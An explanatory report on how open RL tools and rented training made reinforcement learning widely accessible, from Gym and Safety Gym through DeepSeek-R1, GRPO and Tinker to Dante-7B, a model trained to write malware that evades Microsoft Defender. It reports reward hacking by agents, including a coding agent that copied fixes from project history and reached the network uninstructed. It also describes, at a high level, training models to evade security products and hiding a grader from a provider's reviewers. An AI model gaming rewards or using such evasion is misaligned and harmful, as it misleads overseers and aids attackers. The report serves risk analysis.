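By October 2022, users had installed Gym more than 43 million times, 4,500 publications had cited it and 32,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub used it, according to the Farama Foundation. Stable-Baselines3 had about 1.0 million downloads in 30 days in mid-2026, according to PyPI Stats' *stable-baselines3*. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users because automated testing systems may download a package again every time a programmer changes a line, so the number of GitHub projects is probably the best guide to how many people were building with Gym.

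The Farama Foundation wants to go further and make RL practical for "small teams and students". In 2022 it argued that the algorithms were already good enough, since they had controlled fusion experiments and flown F-16s, but that poor tools meant such projects generally needed more than 15 specialists. The foundation may be partly right, but by its own account companies still rarely used RL after six years and 43 million installations of a standard interface. Developers also need a simulator and a suitable reward, which the interface doesn't provide.

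### Reward hacking in simulation

The best-known failure from this period came in 2016, when OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The designers wanted the agent to win the race, but it circled a lagoon instead, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared while crashing and catching fire. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* uses this as a standard example of an agent that maximises its score without taking part in the intended event.

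Suppose finishing the race takes two minutes and earns 1,000 points, while a circle through the lagoon takes ten seconds and earns 100. Circling for two minutes then earns 1,200 points, so an RL algorithm that discovers both options will learn to circle instead of finishing the race, and more training will only make it better at circling.

An agent can also exploit the simulator itself. In an Interconnects post, one researcher recounts how he and his colleagues used a carefully tuned algorithm to train the HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal that moves in two dimensions. The agent moved by exploiting the simulation instead of learning to run as the designers intended. The result went viral among researchers and joined DeepMind's public list of agents that met the literal terms of their task but missed its purpose.

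Nobody was hurt in either case. Neither is evidence that newcomers are more careless, since OpenAI itself trained the boat and experienced researchers trained the cheetah. If anything, free environments made these accidents more useful, because other people could reproduce them on their own computers. Both became teaching examples, whereas Whittlestone and colleagues had feared that failures in simulation would stay private.

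The risk from such exploits depends on where the agent will run. A walking style that relies on a bug in the physics engine will fail on a real robot, and Interconnects notes that this gap between simulation and reality blocks some of the worst exploits. There is no such protection when an agent trains on the same kind of software it will later use. A trick that works in training may well work afterwards, and the agent can carry it out much faster than a robot could act.

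### Safety Gym

OpenAI used the same format to study accidents in *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of environments in which a robot crosses a cluttered space to do a task. There are three robots (a point that can turn and move, a two-wheeled car and a four-legged "Doggo"), three tasks (reach a goal, press a button, push an object) and two levels of difficulty for each task, which makes 18 combinations. Whenever the robot runs into the clutter, the environment returns a cost, separate from the reward.

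OpenAI's reason for separating them is that a fixed penalty is hard to set. Take a self-driving taxi that earns $10 a trip and can drive in two ways:

| Driving style | Trips per hour | Collisions per hour | Net pay with a $50 fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 12 | 0.5 | $95 |
| Careful | 8 | 0.1 | $75 |

With a fine of $50 per collision, reckless driving pays better. The fine has to exceed $100 before careful driving wins, and a designer would not know that figure in advance. In constrained RL, the designer chooses an acceptable number of collisions instead, and the algorithm finds the fine. Written out, the problem is:

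maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

J_R is the expected return, J_C the expected total cost and d the limit. One common solution, the Lagrangian method, trains the agent on J_R − λ(J_C − d) and keeps adjusting λ, which plays the part of the fine:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

The step size η controls how quickly λ changes. If the taxi's limit is 0.1 collisions an hour and it has 0.5, λ rises until the penalty for reckless driving outweighs the reward.

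OpenAI found that agents trained without a constraint often behaved unsafely while pursuing reward. Standard algorithms with a Lagrangian penalty did better than Constrained Policy Optimization, which researchers had designed to enforce constraints, contradicting an earlier result. The easiest environments were simple to solve, but OpenAI thought the hardest might be beyond the methods of the time. It measured unsafe behavior both at the end of training and on average throughout, because an agent that ends up safe may have hit many things while learning.

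The method has two weaknesses that matter outside a simulator. The limit applies to an average, so an agent can meet it and still occasionally have a bad accident. Someone also has to define the cost, and that definition can leave things out, just as a reward can.

Outside researchers later rebuilt the suite as Safety-Gymnasium, which had 2,746 downloads over 30 days in mid-2026, according to pepy.tech's *safety-gymnasium* page. Stable-Baselines3 had roughly 360 times as many. The comparison is a little unfair, because most users are solving toy problems where a crash does no harm, and a careful engineer can add constraints without this package. But it suggests that few people who use the standard training tools also use the standard safety benchmark.

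### Training environments for cyber defence

Computer security was slow to adopt RL. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied the field with the Alan Turing Institute in Britain. In 2016, the US defence research agency DARPA held a contest for programs that attack and defend computers without human help, and the entrants used almost no machine learning. As late as 2020, one of the most advanced RL tools for cybersecurity available online was a bachelor's thesis project, which suggests that few people had tried to build such tools and that it took little to reach the front of the field.

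CSET gives the Gym format part of the credit for the wider growth of RL. Building an environment takes knowledge of the subject, while training an agent takes knowledge of learning algorithms, and the format lets different people do the two jobs. From 2021, defence and intelligence organisations began to build "cyber gyms", which are simulated networks with the same kind of interface as CartPole. CSET lists six of the more detailed ones:

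| Gym | Year | Developer | Purpose | Open source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CybORG | 2021 | Australian defence science agency | Defence | Yes |
| FARLAND | 2021 | MITRE and the US National Security Agency | Both | No |
| CyberBattleSim | 2021 | Microsoft Research | Offence | Yes |
| CyGil | 2022 | Canadian defence research agency | Offence | No |
| Yawning Titan | 2022 | UK defence science laboratory | Both | Yes |
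| PNNL Gym | 2023 | Pacific Northwest National Laboratory | Both | No |

Open release let others change a gym's purpose. Apple adapted Microsoft's attack simulator for defence but did not publish the result. A defensive gym can also be adapted for attack, since CSET found that all the major gyms can produce attacking agents.

CybORG became the basis of a public contest, the CAGE Challenge. In the second round, the agent defended 13 computers, received 62 observations, and could choose among 158 actions, such as cleaning an infected machine or setting up a decoy. The winning agent considered only 36 of those actions, and its neural networks had 20,938 parameters in all. A typical CartPole agent has about 450, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had 8.2 million.

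CSET also timed the winning code and found that each step took about 3.15 milliseconds to simulate and 0.97 milliseconds to choose an action. Network updates were rare enough to add almost no time. At that speed, a million steps take around 70 minutes on one processor and one graphics card, which a student could easily afford.

But real networks are much larger and messier. CSET notes that ten computers with ten programs each, and ten security settings per program, already allow a thousand actions. Some of a defender's observations will be incomplete, and others will be false because an intruder is hiding. Rewards are also a problem, because an agent told only to keep malware off every system may switch them all off. As of 2023, CSET knew of no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use.

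### What a simulated network teaches an attacker

The simplifications in a simple cyber gym limit its use to attackers as well as defenders. The agent picks an attack on a particular machine from a list, and the simulator determines whether it succeeds. The agent can learn which machine to attack first and when to move on to the next, but it does not learn how to find a flaw in real software, write the code to exploit it or avoid a real detector. Professional intruders already have a fair idea of the order in which to do things, and knowing the order is of little use to amateurs who lack the other skills.

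The trained agent is also hard to transfer to a different computer network. A neural network with one output for each of 158 actions on 13 known computers can't be used unchanged in an office with 14. The attacking agents that Microsoft studied couldn't remember a password from one step to the next, which would be a serious handicap in a real attack. In the contest, the attackers followed fixed scripts written by the organisers and did not learn.

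The open cyber gyms of 2021 to 2023 probably added little marginal risk. The published simulators gave attackers less practical help than ordinary manuals and hacking tools. CSET was more concerned that better defenders may later need better attackers to train against, and that a capable attacking agent could do significant harm if someone leaked or stole it. It recommended research into which kinds of defence require an attacking agent, and tight controls on the spread of these agents.

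The interface is the part an attacker could reuse. Someone with a laboratory of real operating systems can put them behind `reset` and `step` in place of the simulated ones, and what the agent learns will then work on real software. Training this way is much slower. If each action takes ten seconds, a million steps take about 116 days on one copy of the laboratory, compared with 70 minutes in CybORG. The attacker can run many copies at once, but has to pay for them and keep them working. The attacker must also write a reliable check for success.

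Language models are not limited to a fixed menu of actions, because they can type any command. They also start with a lot of knowledge about computers, so they need far fewer attempts than an agent that begins by acting at random. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) adapts the gym idea to language models. Its free library covers over 100 kinds of task, including algebra, logic and games, and it generates a practically endless supply of new problems and checks the answers automatically.

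## Open frameworks and rented training for language-model agents

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a language model it trained with RL to solve problems in mathematics, science and programming. OpenAI's o1 could already solve such problems, but OpenAI had kept the model's weights and training method secret. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and described how it had trained the model. About a week later, a team at the University of California, Berkeley reproduced the method on a small scale for less than $30. Free software and rental services now handle much of the remaining work, and a customer can train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters without owning or renting chips.

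### DeepSeek-R1

The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero. The company started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had learned to predict text, and skipped the usual step of training it on worked solutions. In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program rewarded final answers that matched the known one, or code that passed a set of tests, and gave a second reward for putting the reasoning between the correct tags. Over 10,400 steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

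The answers also became much longer, although nobody rewarded length. The model began to check and revise its work, although DeepSeek had not written examples of this for it to copy. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common.

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read, so DeepSeek made R1 by adding example conversations, more supervised training and a second round of RL for helpfulness and safety. It then used about 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning written by its own model, to train six smaller models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The small models were more useful than R1 to people with little money, because the smallest fits on an ordinary graphics card.

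### How GRPO works

PPO, the older algorithm, usually needs a second network to predict the reward, and this network may be as large as the language model itself. DeepSeek's researchers introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO replaces the prediction with the average score of several answers to the same question. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this reduces the number of copies of the model in memory from three to two.

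One update works like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question.
2. A grader gives each answer i a reward rᵢ.
3. The algorithm computes each answer's advantage: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative advantage become less probable.

Suppose the model writes eight answers, two of them correct, and the grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

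| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

If a fraction p of the answers are correct, GRPO gives each correct answer √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one −√(p/(1 − p)). Rare successes therefore have the largest effect on the model, which helps if they are real. But if a question is too hard to solve honestly and one answer in eight passes by exploiting the grader, that answer also gets +2.65. GRPO can't distinguish exploits from real solutions, and it reinforces both most strongly when they are rare.

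Two further terms limit each update. For an answer with advantage A, the algorithm maximises:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − βD

Here ρ is the answer's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With ε = 0.2, the objective stops increasing once an update has made a good answer 20% more probable. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference model, and β sets the penalty for moving. In the R1-Zero run, β was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty discouraged sudden changes but did little to keep the model close to its starting point.

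### Cheap replications

The Berkeley project, TinyZero, trained a small model to play Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The published instructions in *TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) require two GPUs, the processors that do most AI training, and use a 3-billion-parameter model from Qwen, the open-weight family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. News coverage exaggerated the result. The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* is accurate about the cost and the game, but a model that has learned one number puzzle is not a replacement for R1. Countdown is also unusually easy to train on with RL because a few lines of code can check any answer.

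*Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, April 2025), from the University of Southern California, came closer to a general result. The team trained DeepSeek's smallest released model further on mathematics problems, using two GPUs that rented for about $1 an hour each. Their best model cost $9, including $1 for testing. It solved 13 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7 for the original model. Solving six more problems on one short test is not strong evidence of a large improvement, especially since the $9 model was the best of several saved versions.

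All the experiments in the paper together cost $526, about 58 times the $9 cost of the best run. Even that total excludes earlier work the team relied on. The team used other groups' training problems and recommended settings, so it hardly had to search for settings of its own, and it started with a model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason. The $9 is a fair estimate of what it costs to repeat the last step of a long process after others have paid for the rest. It may still be the relevant figure for someone considering misuse, because the earlier work was published.

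### Training under 1% of the parameters

Wang and colleagues saved money with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called weight matrices, and ordinary training adjusts every number. LoRA leaves the original matrix W unchanged and learns a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each contains 65,536 numbers, so the algorithm trains 131,072 numbers, or about 0.8% of the number in the original matrix.

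LoRA mainly saves memory. A typical training program stores three extra values for every number it trains: the current gradient and two running averages of past gradients. For this matrix, full training needs about 50 million extra values and LoRA needs about 400,000. The GPU must still hold all of W and use it to write every answer, so a laptop can't train a very large model even with LoRA.

Wang and colleagues suggest that LoRA works so well because RL mainly teaches the model a format for reasoning and leaves its knowledge unchanged. They offer only partial support for this hypothesis. If it is right, a cheap RL run mostly draws out abilities that the starting model already has. That would be a further reason to expect a stronger open-weight model to help an attacker more than better RL code would.

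### The cost of renting GPUs

The basic formula is:

cost = number of GPUs × hours × price per GPU-hour

| Run | GPUs | Hours | Price per GPU-hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 H800 | 198 | $2 | about $203,000 |
| R1, after R1-Zero | 512 H800 | 80 | $2 | about $82,000 |
| Best Tina model, training only | 2 L40S | about 4 | $1 | $8 |

The H800 is a data-centre chip, and the L40S is a cheaper one with 48 gigabytes of memory. The prices are from 2025, and the $2 is the rental price DeepSeek assumed. Small runs would stay cheap even if rental prices were much higher, since the Tina run would cost $32 at four times the price.

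Preparing examples adds another $10,000, bringing DeepSeek's total to $294,000. That excludes earlier experiments on a smaller model and the training of DeepSeek-V3-Base. The Independent's reported figure of less than $6 million for DeepSeek's model covers training the base model, and is about 20 times the cost of the RL.

### What the open frameworks do

A training run for an agent involves several programs. One writes the answers, another grades them, a third updates the model, and something has to keep them all working together across many GPUs. In 2025 and 2026 companies and universities released free software for each part:

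| Tool | What it does for the user |
|---|---|
| verl | Runs GRPO, PPO and similar algorithms across several GPUs |
| AReaL | Keeps the GPUs busy while slow answers finish |
| NeMo Gym | Connects a model to tasks, tools and graders |
| OpenEnv | Gives environments for language-model agents a common interface, much as Gym did for simulators |
| Agent Lightning 1.0 | Trains an existing agent without a rewrite |

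AReaL, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Ant Group, reduces the time GPUs spend idle. In a simple system, every GPU waits until the slowest answer in the batch is complete, so a few very long answers can waste most of the machine's time. AReaL lets some GPUs keep generating answers while others update the model. Some answers therefore come from a slightly outdated version of the model, and the algorithm has to correct for this. *AREAL* (Fu, 2025) reports training up to 2.77 times faster on the same number of GPUs. The AReaL Team also supplies an example that downloads a small model and a set of school mathematics problems and starts GRPO with a single command. Moving the example to a cluster of 16 GPUs takes a few changes to the settings.

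NeMo Gym, made by the chip company NVIDIA, supplies the environment. NVIDIA says it trained its Nemotron 3 Super model with 21 of the library's graders and 37 datasets, and that the model made about 1.2 million attempts. It also says a small experiment on a model with 1 to 8 billion parameters can start on one modern GPU.

An agent product consists of a model and a harness, a program that gives the model tools, runs its commands and selects the text it receives next. Users of older frameworks were expected to rebuild the harness inside the training software. Microsoft's Agent Lightning, described in *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), instead places a relay between the harness and the model. The harness sends its requests to the relay's address and otherwise works as usual, while the relay records each request and reply for training. The framework has about 3,500 lines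 of code, but it relies on verl for the learning itself. AReaL offers a similar connection.

The relay makes it harder to calculate advantages. A harness may start helper agents or summarise a long conversation, so one attempt at a task can become several pieces of training data. An attempt can also split when the software divides a word differently from the model. The model may write "having" as "h" and "aving", and the software may later read it back as "hav" and "ing", so the two records no longer match. In the Microsoft team's coding runs, 36% of attempts stayed in one piece, and the average attempt produced 2.4 pieces.

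If one attempt succeeds and is split into three pieces, while another fails and stays whole, averaging over attempts gives a mean reward of 1/2, but averaging over pieces gives 3/4. The second method penalises the failure three times as heavily as it rewards each piece of the success, only because of how the software split the text. A study by He and colleagues found that popular frameworks differ in which average they use. When the team changed only this, the score on its test tasks fell from 35.0% to 33.1%, even though averaging over attempts should be better. The score rose to 38.2% when they also corrected how the algorithm weights long attempts.

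A beginner who picks a framework is unlikely to notice a wrong choice of this kind, because the program keeps running and the model may still improve.

With both corrections and about 6,000 training tasks, the team raised the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software bugs, from 41.8% to 56.4%. Microsoft released the framework, the cleaned data and the training scripts, so others can repeat the run. He and colleagues say complete examples for coding agents had been rare.

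### A coding agent that sets up the run

Software agents can now do some of the setup. In a demonstration by NVIDIA, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running the GPT-5.5 model, to prepare a short RL test on a rented machine with one L40S GPU. Codex downloaded a model that handles text and images, fixed software conflicts, put large files in the right place and completed a training step in about 40 minutes to an hour. It then wrote a new environment in which a model counts coloured stars in a picture. Later in the demonstration, it implemented an RL algorithm from a research paper and began a 10-hour training run.

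This result comes from NVIDIA, which sells the chips, wrote the training software and gave Codex written instructions about the machine, so it doesn't show how often a newcomer would succeed with a different setup. In the most impressive experiment, the model's accuracy at counting stars rose from 25.0% to 96.9%, but NVIDIA's published prompt asked for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies correct answers, rather than RL. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an agent can manage a training project, but weak evidence that it can make RL work on a new task.

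Many people who understood their subject but not GPU clusters used to be unable to install the training software. If an agent can install it for them, more of them will be able to train models, but some will run a reward function they haven't read. NVIDIA advises users to score 50 to 100 of the model's outputs with the reward function before training and compare the scores with their own judgement. If the model already exploits the reward function with some trick in 1% of its answers, a sample of 100 will contain at least one example about 63% of the time. This check can't catch a trick that the model only discovers during training.

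### Tinker

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, rents out training itself. Its service, Tinker, began in October 2025 as a private beta to which researchers had to apply, as InfoQ (2025) reported. The customer writes a short program and runs it on an ordinary computer, while Thinking Machines does the heavy calculations on its own machines. Sacra, a research firm, lists four basic operations. A GRPO run would use them as follows:

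1. `sample` asks the model for a group of answers. The customer's program grades them and computes the advantages.
2. `forward_backward` calculates how each trained parameter should change.
3. `optim_step` makes the change.
4. `save_state` stores the result.

Tinker uses LoRA, so many customers can share one copy of a large model, each with their own small adjustment to its weights. According to eWeek's *Mira Murati’s AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker*, the company attributes its low prices to this sharing.

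In November 2026, Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* listed the company's own Inkling family and models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, OpenAI, NVIDIA and others. Customers pay per million tokens (words or pieces of words), with separate prices for reading a prompt, writing an answer and training on the result. The last column below gives the estimated cost of a modest GRPO run with 500 steps, 32 questions per step and eight answers to each question, or 128,000 answers in total. The estimate assumes 200 tokens per question and 1,000 per answer, with no discount for repeated prompts.

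| Model | Parameters | Read | Write | Train | Example run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21 billion | $0.18 | $0.45 | $0.396 | about $120 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | $0.30 | $0.807 | $1.463 | about $340 |
| Inkling | 975 billion | $1.87 | $4.68 | $5.61 | about $1,500 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | $6.00 | $25.00 | $32.00 | about $8,300 |

GPT-OSS-20B is cheaper than the smaller Qwen model because it uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token. Answer length affects cost as much as the choice of model does. If every answer reached 32,768 tokens, the limit for most of the R1-Zero run, the Qwen example would cost about $9,600. Agents that read files and run commands also produce long records, so the low prices for short mathematics answers are a poor guide to the cost of training an agent.

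For small models, renting GPUs is often cheaper than using Tinker. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, estimates that Tinker costs two to four times as much as the raw computing time for a model that customers could run on their own. Huynh was writing for Beam, a cloud company with an interest in the comparison, but the conclusion is plausible because Tinker's price includes the engineering.

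Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* exclude people and companies under sanctions, and anyone in a country under a comprehensive embargo. Customers must give accurate account details and may not hide their identity, but the terms do not require them to describe their project or show expertise. The terms forbid fraud, the transmission of viruses, any use that promotes violence, and the development of competing products. They also forbid uploading health and financial information, which rules out some harmless projects. The company may suspend an account immediately if it reasonably decides that the customer is breaking the rules or poses a security risk.

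The terms allow but do not require Thinking Machines to review what customers do, automatically or by hand. The company promises not to train its own models on customers' data. It handles the prompts, the answers and the numbers that tell the model which answers to favor, but the grader can run on the customer's computer. Someone training a model to get past a security product could run the product on their own computer and send Tinker only the resulting scores. A reviewer would then see thousands of attempts at a program but not the test they were meant to pass, though the programs alone might raise suspicion.

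Customers can download a model they have trained if it is based on a supported open-weight model from another company. They cannot download versions of Thinking Machines' own models unless the company agrees in writing. However, the company has published the original weights of its Inkling model, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported in July. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits anyone who downloads them from creating malicious code or removing the model's safeguards, but the company cannot monitor what happens on other people's machines. Sacra reports that customers could train the next model, Inkling 2 Small, on Tinker from 5 November 2026, but that the weights would not be released publicly until after outside safety testing. Unlike OpenAI's delay with GPT-2, this delay lets the company observe people training the model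 before it loses control of the weights.

Monitoring probably matters most for the largest models. A person who wants to train a 9-billion-parameter model for a bad purpose can rent two GPUs and use AReaL, avoiding both Tinker's reviewers and its higher price. Very few people can do this with a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. A hosted service greatly expands what everyone else can do, and its provider can refuse to serve them.

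### What remains scarce

Large clusters are still hard to get. At two bytes per parameter, R1's 671 billion parameters take up about 1.3 terabytes, so it would take 28 L40S cards just to hold the model before training began. Even if the model fitted on two H800s, the R1-Zero run would take almost six years on them at DeepSeek's rate of progress per chip.

Differences in computing power separate what universities can study from what companies can build. The Berkeley and Southern California teams each used two GPUs, and DeepSeek used 512. The Southern California team chose a minimal setup, so the comparison doesn't measure what universities own. But small runs have become the natural way for academics to study RL, and a finding about a model with 1.5 billion parameters may not hold for one several hundred times larger. Hosted training narrows the gap, since many research grants can cover a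 few thousand dollars of it. Some of the gap remains because outsiders can train only the models a provider lists and use only the operations it offers. Thinking Machines has already retired more than 20 models, which makes it harder to repeat older experiments on its service.

Developers who can pay for training also need good environments, as the Microsoft team found with SWE-smith, a free collection of 59,136 programming tasks. Almost a third of the tasks had no description of the problem, and another 1,265 lacked the faulty code. Some required running more than 7,000 tests for each attempt. After removing the unusable tasks, He and colleagues had the starting model try each remaining task four times and discarded those it always solved. They kept about 5,000 that it solved sometimes and added 1,000 that it never solved, so the training set contained only about a tenth of the original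 collection. Training on the unfiltered data would have used much of the budget on tasks that could teach the model nothing.

Experts had to spend time cleaning the data and noticing that attempts were breaking into pieces. When specialists share the results of such work, as Microsoft did, a coding agent becomes much easier for everyone else to train. In a field with no such release, a newcomer has to start with the equivalent of SWE-smith's empty descriptions. Access therefore improves unevenly, depending on which subjects well-funded teams choose to publish on. So far these have mostly been mathematics and programming. A programming agent is of some use to an attacker, but the shared tasks train it to repair software.

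### What narrow rewards leave out

The developers have reported clear examples of reward hacking in language models. He et al. found that their coding agent sometimes copied the solution instead of fixing the bug. It searched the project's saved history for the corrected version, downloaded the original source code from the internet, or obtained it through Python's package installer or networking tools. The team disabled the history commands, hid the history folder and blocked network access except to approved services.

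The agent's attempts to go online were harmless because it was only trying to get a public file. But nobody had told it to do this, and it used several routes. The same behaviour in a training environment with passwords or access to a company network could do real damage. Microsoft included its safeguards in the release, which partly addresses the concern that newcomers get the learning algorithm without the checks.

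DeepSeek's experience with learned rewards was different. For tasks such as writing, it trained a separate model to predict which answers people would find helpful. During training, predicted helpfulness kept rising while the main model's performance on programming problems fell. *DeepSeek-R1* treats this as reward hacking. DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, and never for reasoning problems.

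A model can also lose a good habit without exploiting anything. R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning because its reward depended only on the answer and the tags. DeepSeek added a reward for using one language. In a test on a smaller model, language consistency gradually declined without this reward and stayed stable with it. The added reward slightly lowered the model's score on programming problems, so a developer interested only in the score would have left it out.

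Safety training may be vulnerable in the same way. DeepSeek used 106,000 prompts, with answers labelled safe or unsafe, to train a reward for harmlessness. Users who download a model and train it further with a simple check for correct answers usually have no such reward. If refusing a request scores 0 and complying sometimes scores 1, GRPO will make refusals less probable, even if the user doesn't intend this. How much of the safety training survives will depend on the tasks, the length of the run and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Ordinary mathematics problems don't call for refusals, so training on them puts much less direct pressure on refusals than training on hacking exercises would.

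Both companies reported problems in systems they wanted other people to use, which makes the reports more credible. But they were trying to raise a score, and they looked hardest at faults that interfered with that. Neither report gives the share of attempts that involved cheating, so the reports don't show whether newcomers have more such accidents than large laboratories do. Microsoft's safeguards also fit only one kind of task. A user who trains an agent to answer email or manage a server can't cut off the network, because the agent needs it.

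## Dante-7B, a small model trained to write evasive malware

In August 2025 Kyle Avery of the security firm Outflank presented Dante-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters he had trained with RL to write malware. About 8% of its programs got past a leading Microsoft security product without triggering an alert, compared with roughly 1% or less for much larger general models. The computing cost was about $1,350. Outflank released the model for anyone to download. It is probably the clearest public example of cheap RL producing something a criminal might want, so it is a good test of the claim that wider access to RL will lead to more misuse.

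### What Avery built

Outflank sells tools to red teams, specialists whom companies hire to attack their networks and find weaknesses before criminals do. Like criminals, red teams need software that security products miss. Dante-7B writes one kind, called a loader, a small program that starts another program while attracting as little attention as possible. Its loaders had to evade Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, which companies install on employees' computers to detect intruders and alert security staff.

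Outflank's *Training Specialist Models* (2025), Avery's account of the project, explains why he wanted his own model. Many commercial models refuse to help with malware, even for legitimate testing, and the free models small enough to run privately weren't good enough. Avery guessed that a small model could beat large ones if it had to learn only one skill. He started from an open-weight model in Alibaba's Qwen family.

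Malware suits RL because a computer can check the output. Avery relies on "Verifier's Law", a rule of thumb from the OpenAI researcher Jason Wei, which lists five properties that make a task easier to train on: people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score tracks quality closely, and some answers can score better than others. Mathematics problems usually lack the last property, since an answer is either right or wrong. Avery argues that malware has all five, because fewer and milder alerts are always better for the attacker.

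This case is worrying because the score closely matched the malware's quality. Avery scored the malware with the same product he wanted it to defeat, so what the model learned in training applied directly to evading that product.

### What the 8% means

Avery measured success in four stages: whether the program compiled, whether it worked on a computer with no security software, whether it avoided serious alerts from Microsoft's product, and whether it avoided all alerts. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly tied with Dante-7B at the first stage but fell well behind at the later ones. Dante-7B's programs avoided all alerts a little over 8% of the time.

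The figures for the other models come from an interview that Avery gave to the news site Dark Reading, and reports of it disagree. Mott's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender* gives success rates of less than 1% for Anthropic's model and less than 0.5% for DeepSeek's. Windows Central's *AI-powered malware eludes Microsoft Defender's security checks 8% of the time* gives 1.1% for DeepSeek-R1. In a test of a few hundred programs, the two DeepSeek figures would differ by only one or two programs. By either figure, Dante-7B succeeded at least seven times as often as DeepSeek's model, which has almost 100 times as many parameters.

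A low success rate matters less if attempts are cheap, and Outflank puts the cost of generating a program at a fraction of a cent. If attempts succeed independently, eight of them give about a 49% chance of at least one success. That figure is probably too high, because programs written by the same model resemble each other and tend to fail together. Still, Avery found that reliability improved substantially with eight attempts.

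The general models also look more useful when a user can try repeatedly. A 50% chance of at least one success takes about 8 attempts at a success rate of 8% and about 69 at a rate of 1%. The training therefore mainly reduced the number of attempts needed. It also gave the user privacy, because a commercial provider may notice and close an account that repeatedly asks for malware.

Neither route helps an attacker who can't tell which program will work. A failed attempt on a victim's computer sets off an alert, so the attacker needs a private copy of the security product for testing. Avery's 8% also covers only one step of an attack. The attacker still has to get the program onto somebody's computer, and later actions may also set off alerts.

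### The cost of the project

Avery's slides, *Training Specialist Models* (2025), give the time and cost of the two stages of training, both on eight H100s, a data-centre chip:

| Stage | Hours | GPU-hours | Cost | Cost per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 13 | 104 | $250 | $2.40 |
| RL | 56 | 448 | $1,100 | $2.46 |
| Total | 69 | 552 | $1,350 | $2.45 |

The total is under half a percent of what DeepSeek reported for R1, and the run used far less computing power than the thresholds in laws on AI training. Avery stopped training because of the cost, although the model's score was still rising.

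Some of the coverage mistook the three months Avery spent developing the project for the time it took to train the model. The headlines in Tom's Hardware, where Mott's article appeared, and Windows Central both refer to three months of training. Smith, in *AI-Generated Malware Bypasses Microsoft Defender 8% of the Time*, adds that it took place on consumer hardware. The training actually took less than three days on rented data-centre chips. Windows Central also reports that Avery spent $1,500 to $1,600, slightly more than the slides show. The difference might be the cost of failed runs or of the computers that tested the malware.

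Three months of full-time work is about 520 hours. At $50 an hour, which is probably low for such a specialist, Avery's time would be worth $26,000, or 19 times the computing bill. A tool that cut the three months to three weeks would therefore reduce the project's cost far more than even a much lower GPU price. Coding agents may already be saving time on the routine parts, since one set up an RL run for NVIDIA in about an hour.

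### Who could repeat it

One person with $1,350 could not have built Dante-7B without DeepSeek's R1 paper and a free model to start from. Avery found OpenAI's description of o1 too vague to reproduce, but he presented Dante-7B less than seven months after DeepSeek released R1. The training software he extended was also free.

Outflank concludes that anyone could train such a model without knowing how to evade the security product. Some evidence supports this strong claim. Avery wrote none of the malware the model learned from, and his slides describe him as an "AI hobbyist". Because he used RL, he also largely did not have to search for examples of effective malware.

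According to the slides, RL with automatic checks "does not require a dataset of examples". That is true of the RL stage, but the supervised stage before it used examples, including some malware. Avery left out the few that evaded Microsoft's product, so the model had to find ways to evade it by trial and error, though it started with some knowledge of what a loader looks like.

"Anyone" is also too strong, because the same slides give Avery's background as red teaming. He knew which part of an attack to automate, how to run thousands of malware samples safely, and what counts as success. He told Dark Reading that the original model wrote working malware perhaps once in a thousand attempts, and even that malware evaded nothing. That is far below the 2–3% pass rate that Epoch AI's interviewees wanted. A batch of 64 attempts would contain a success only about 6% of the time, so a beginner who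 started the training would mostly see scores of zero and might well give up.

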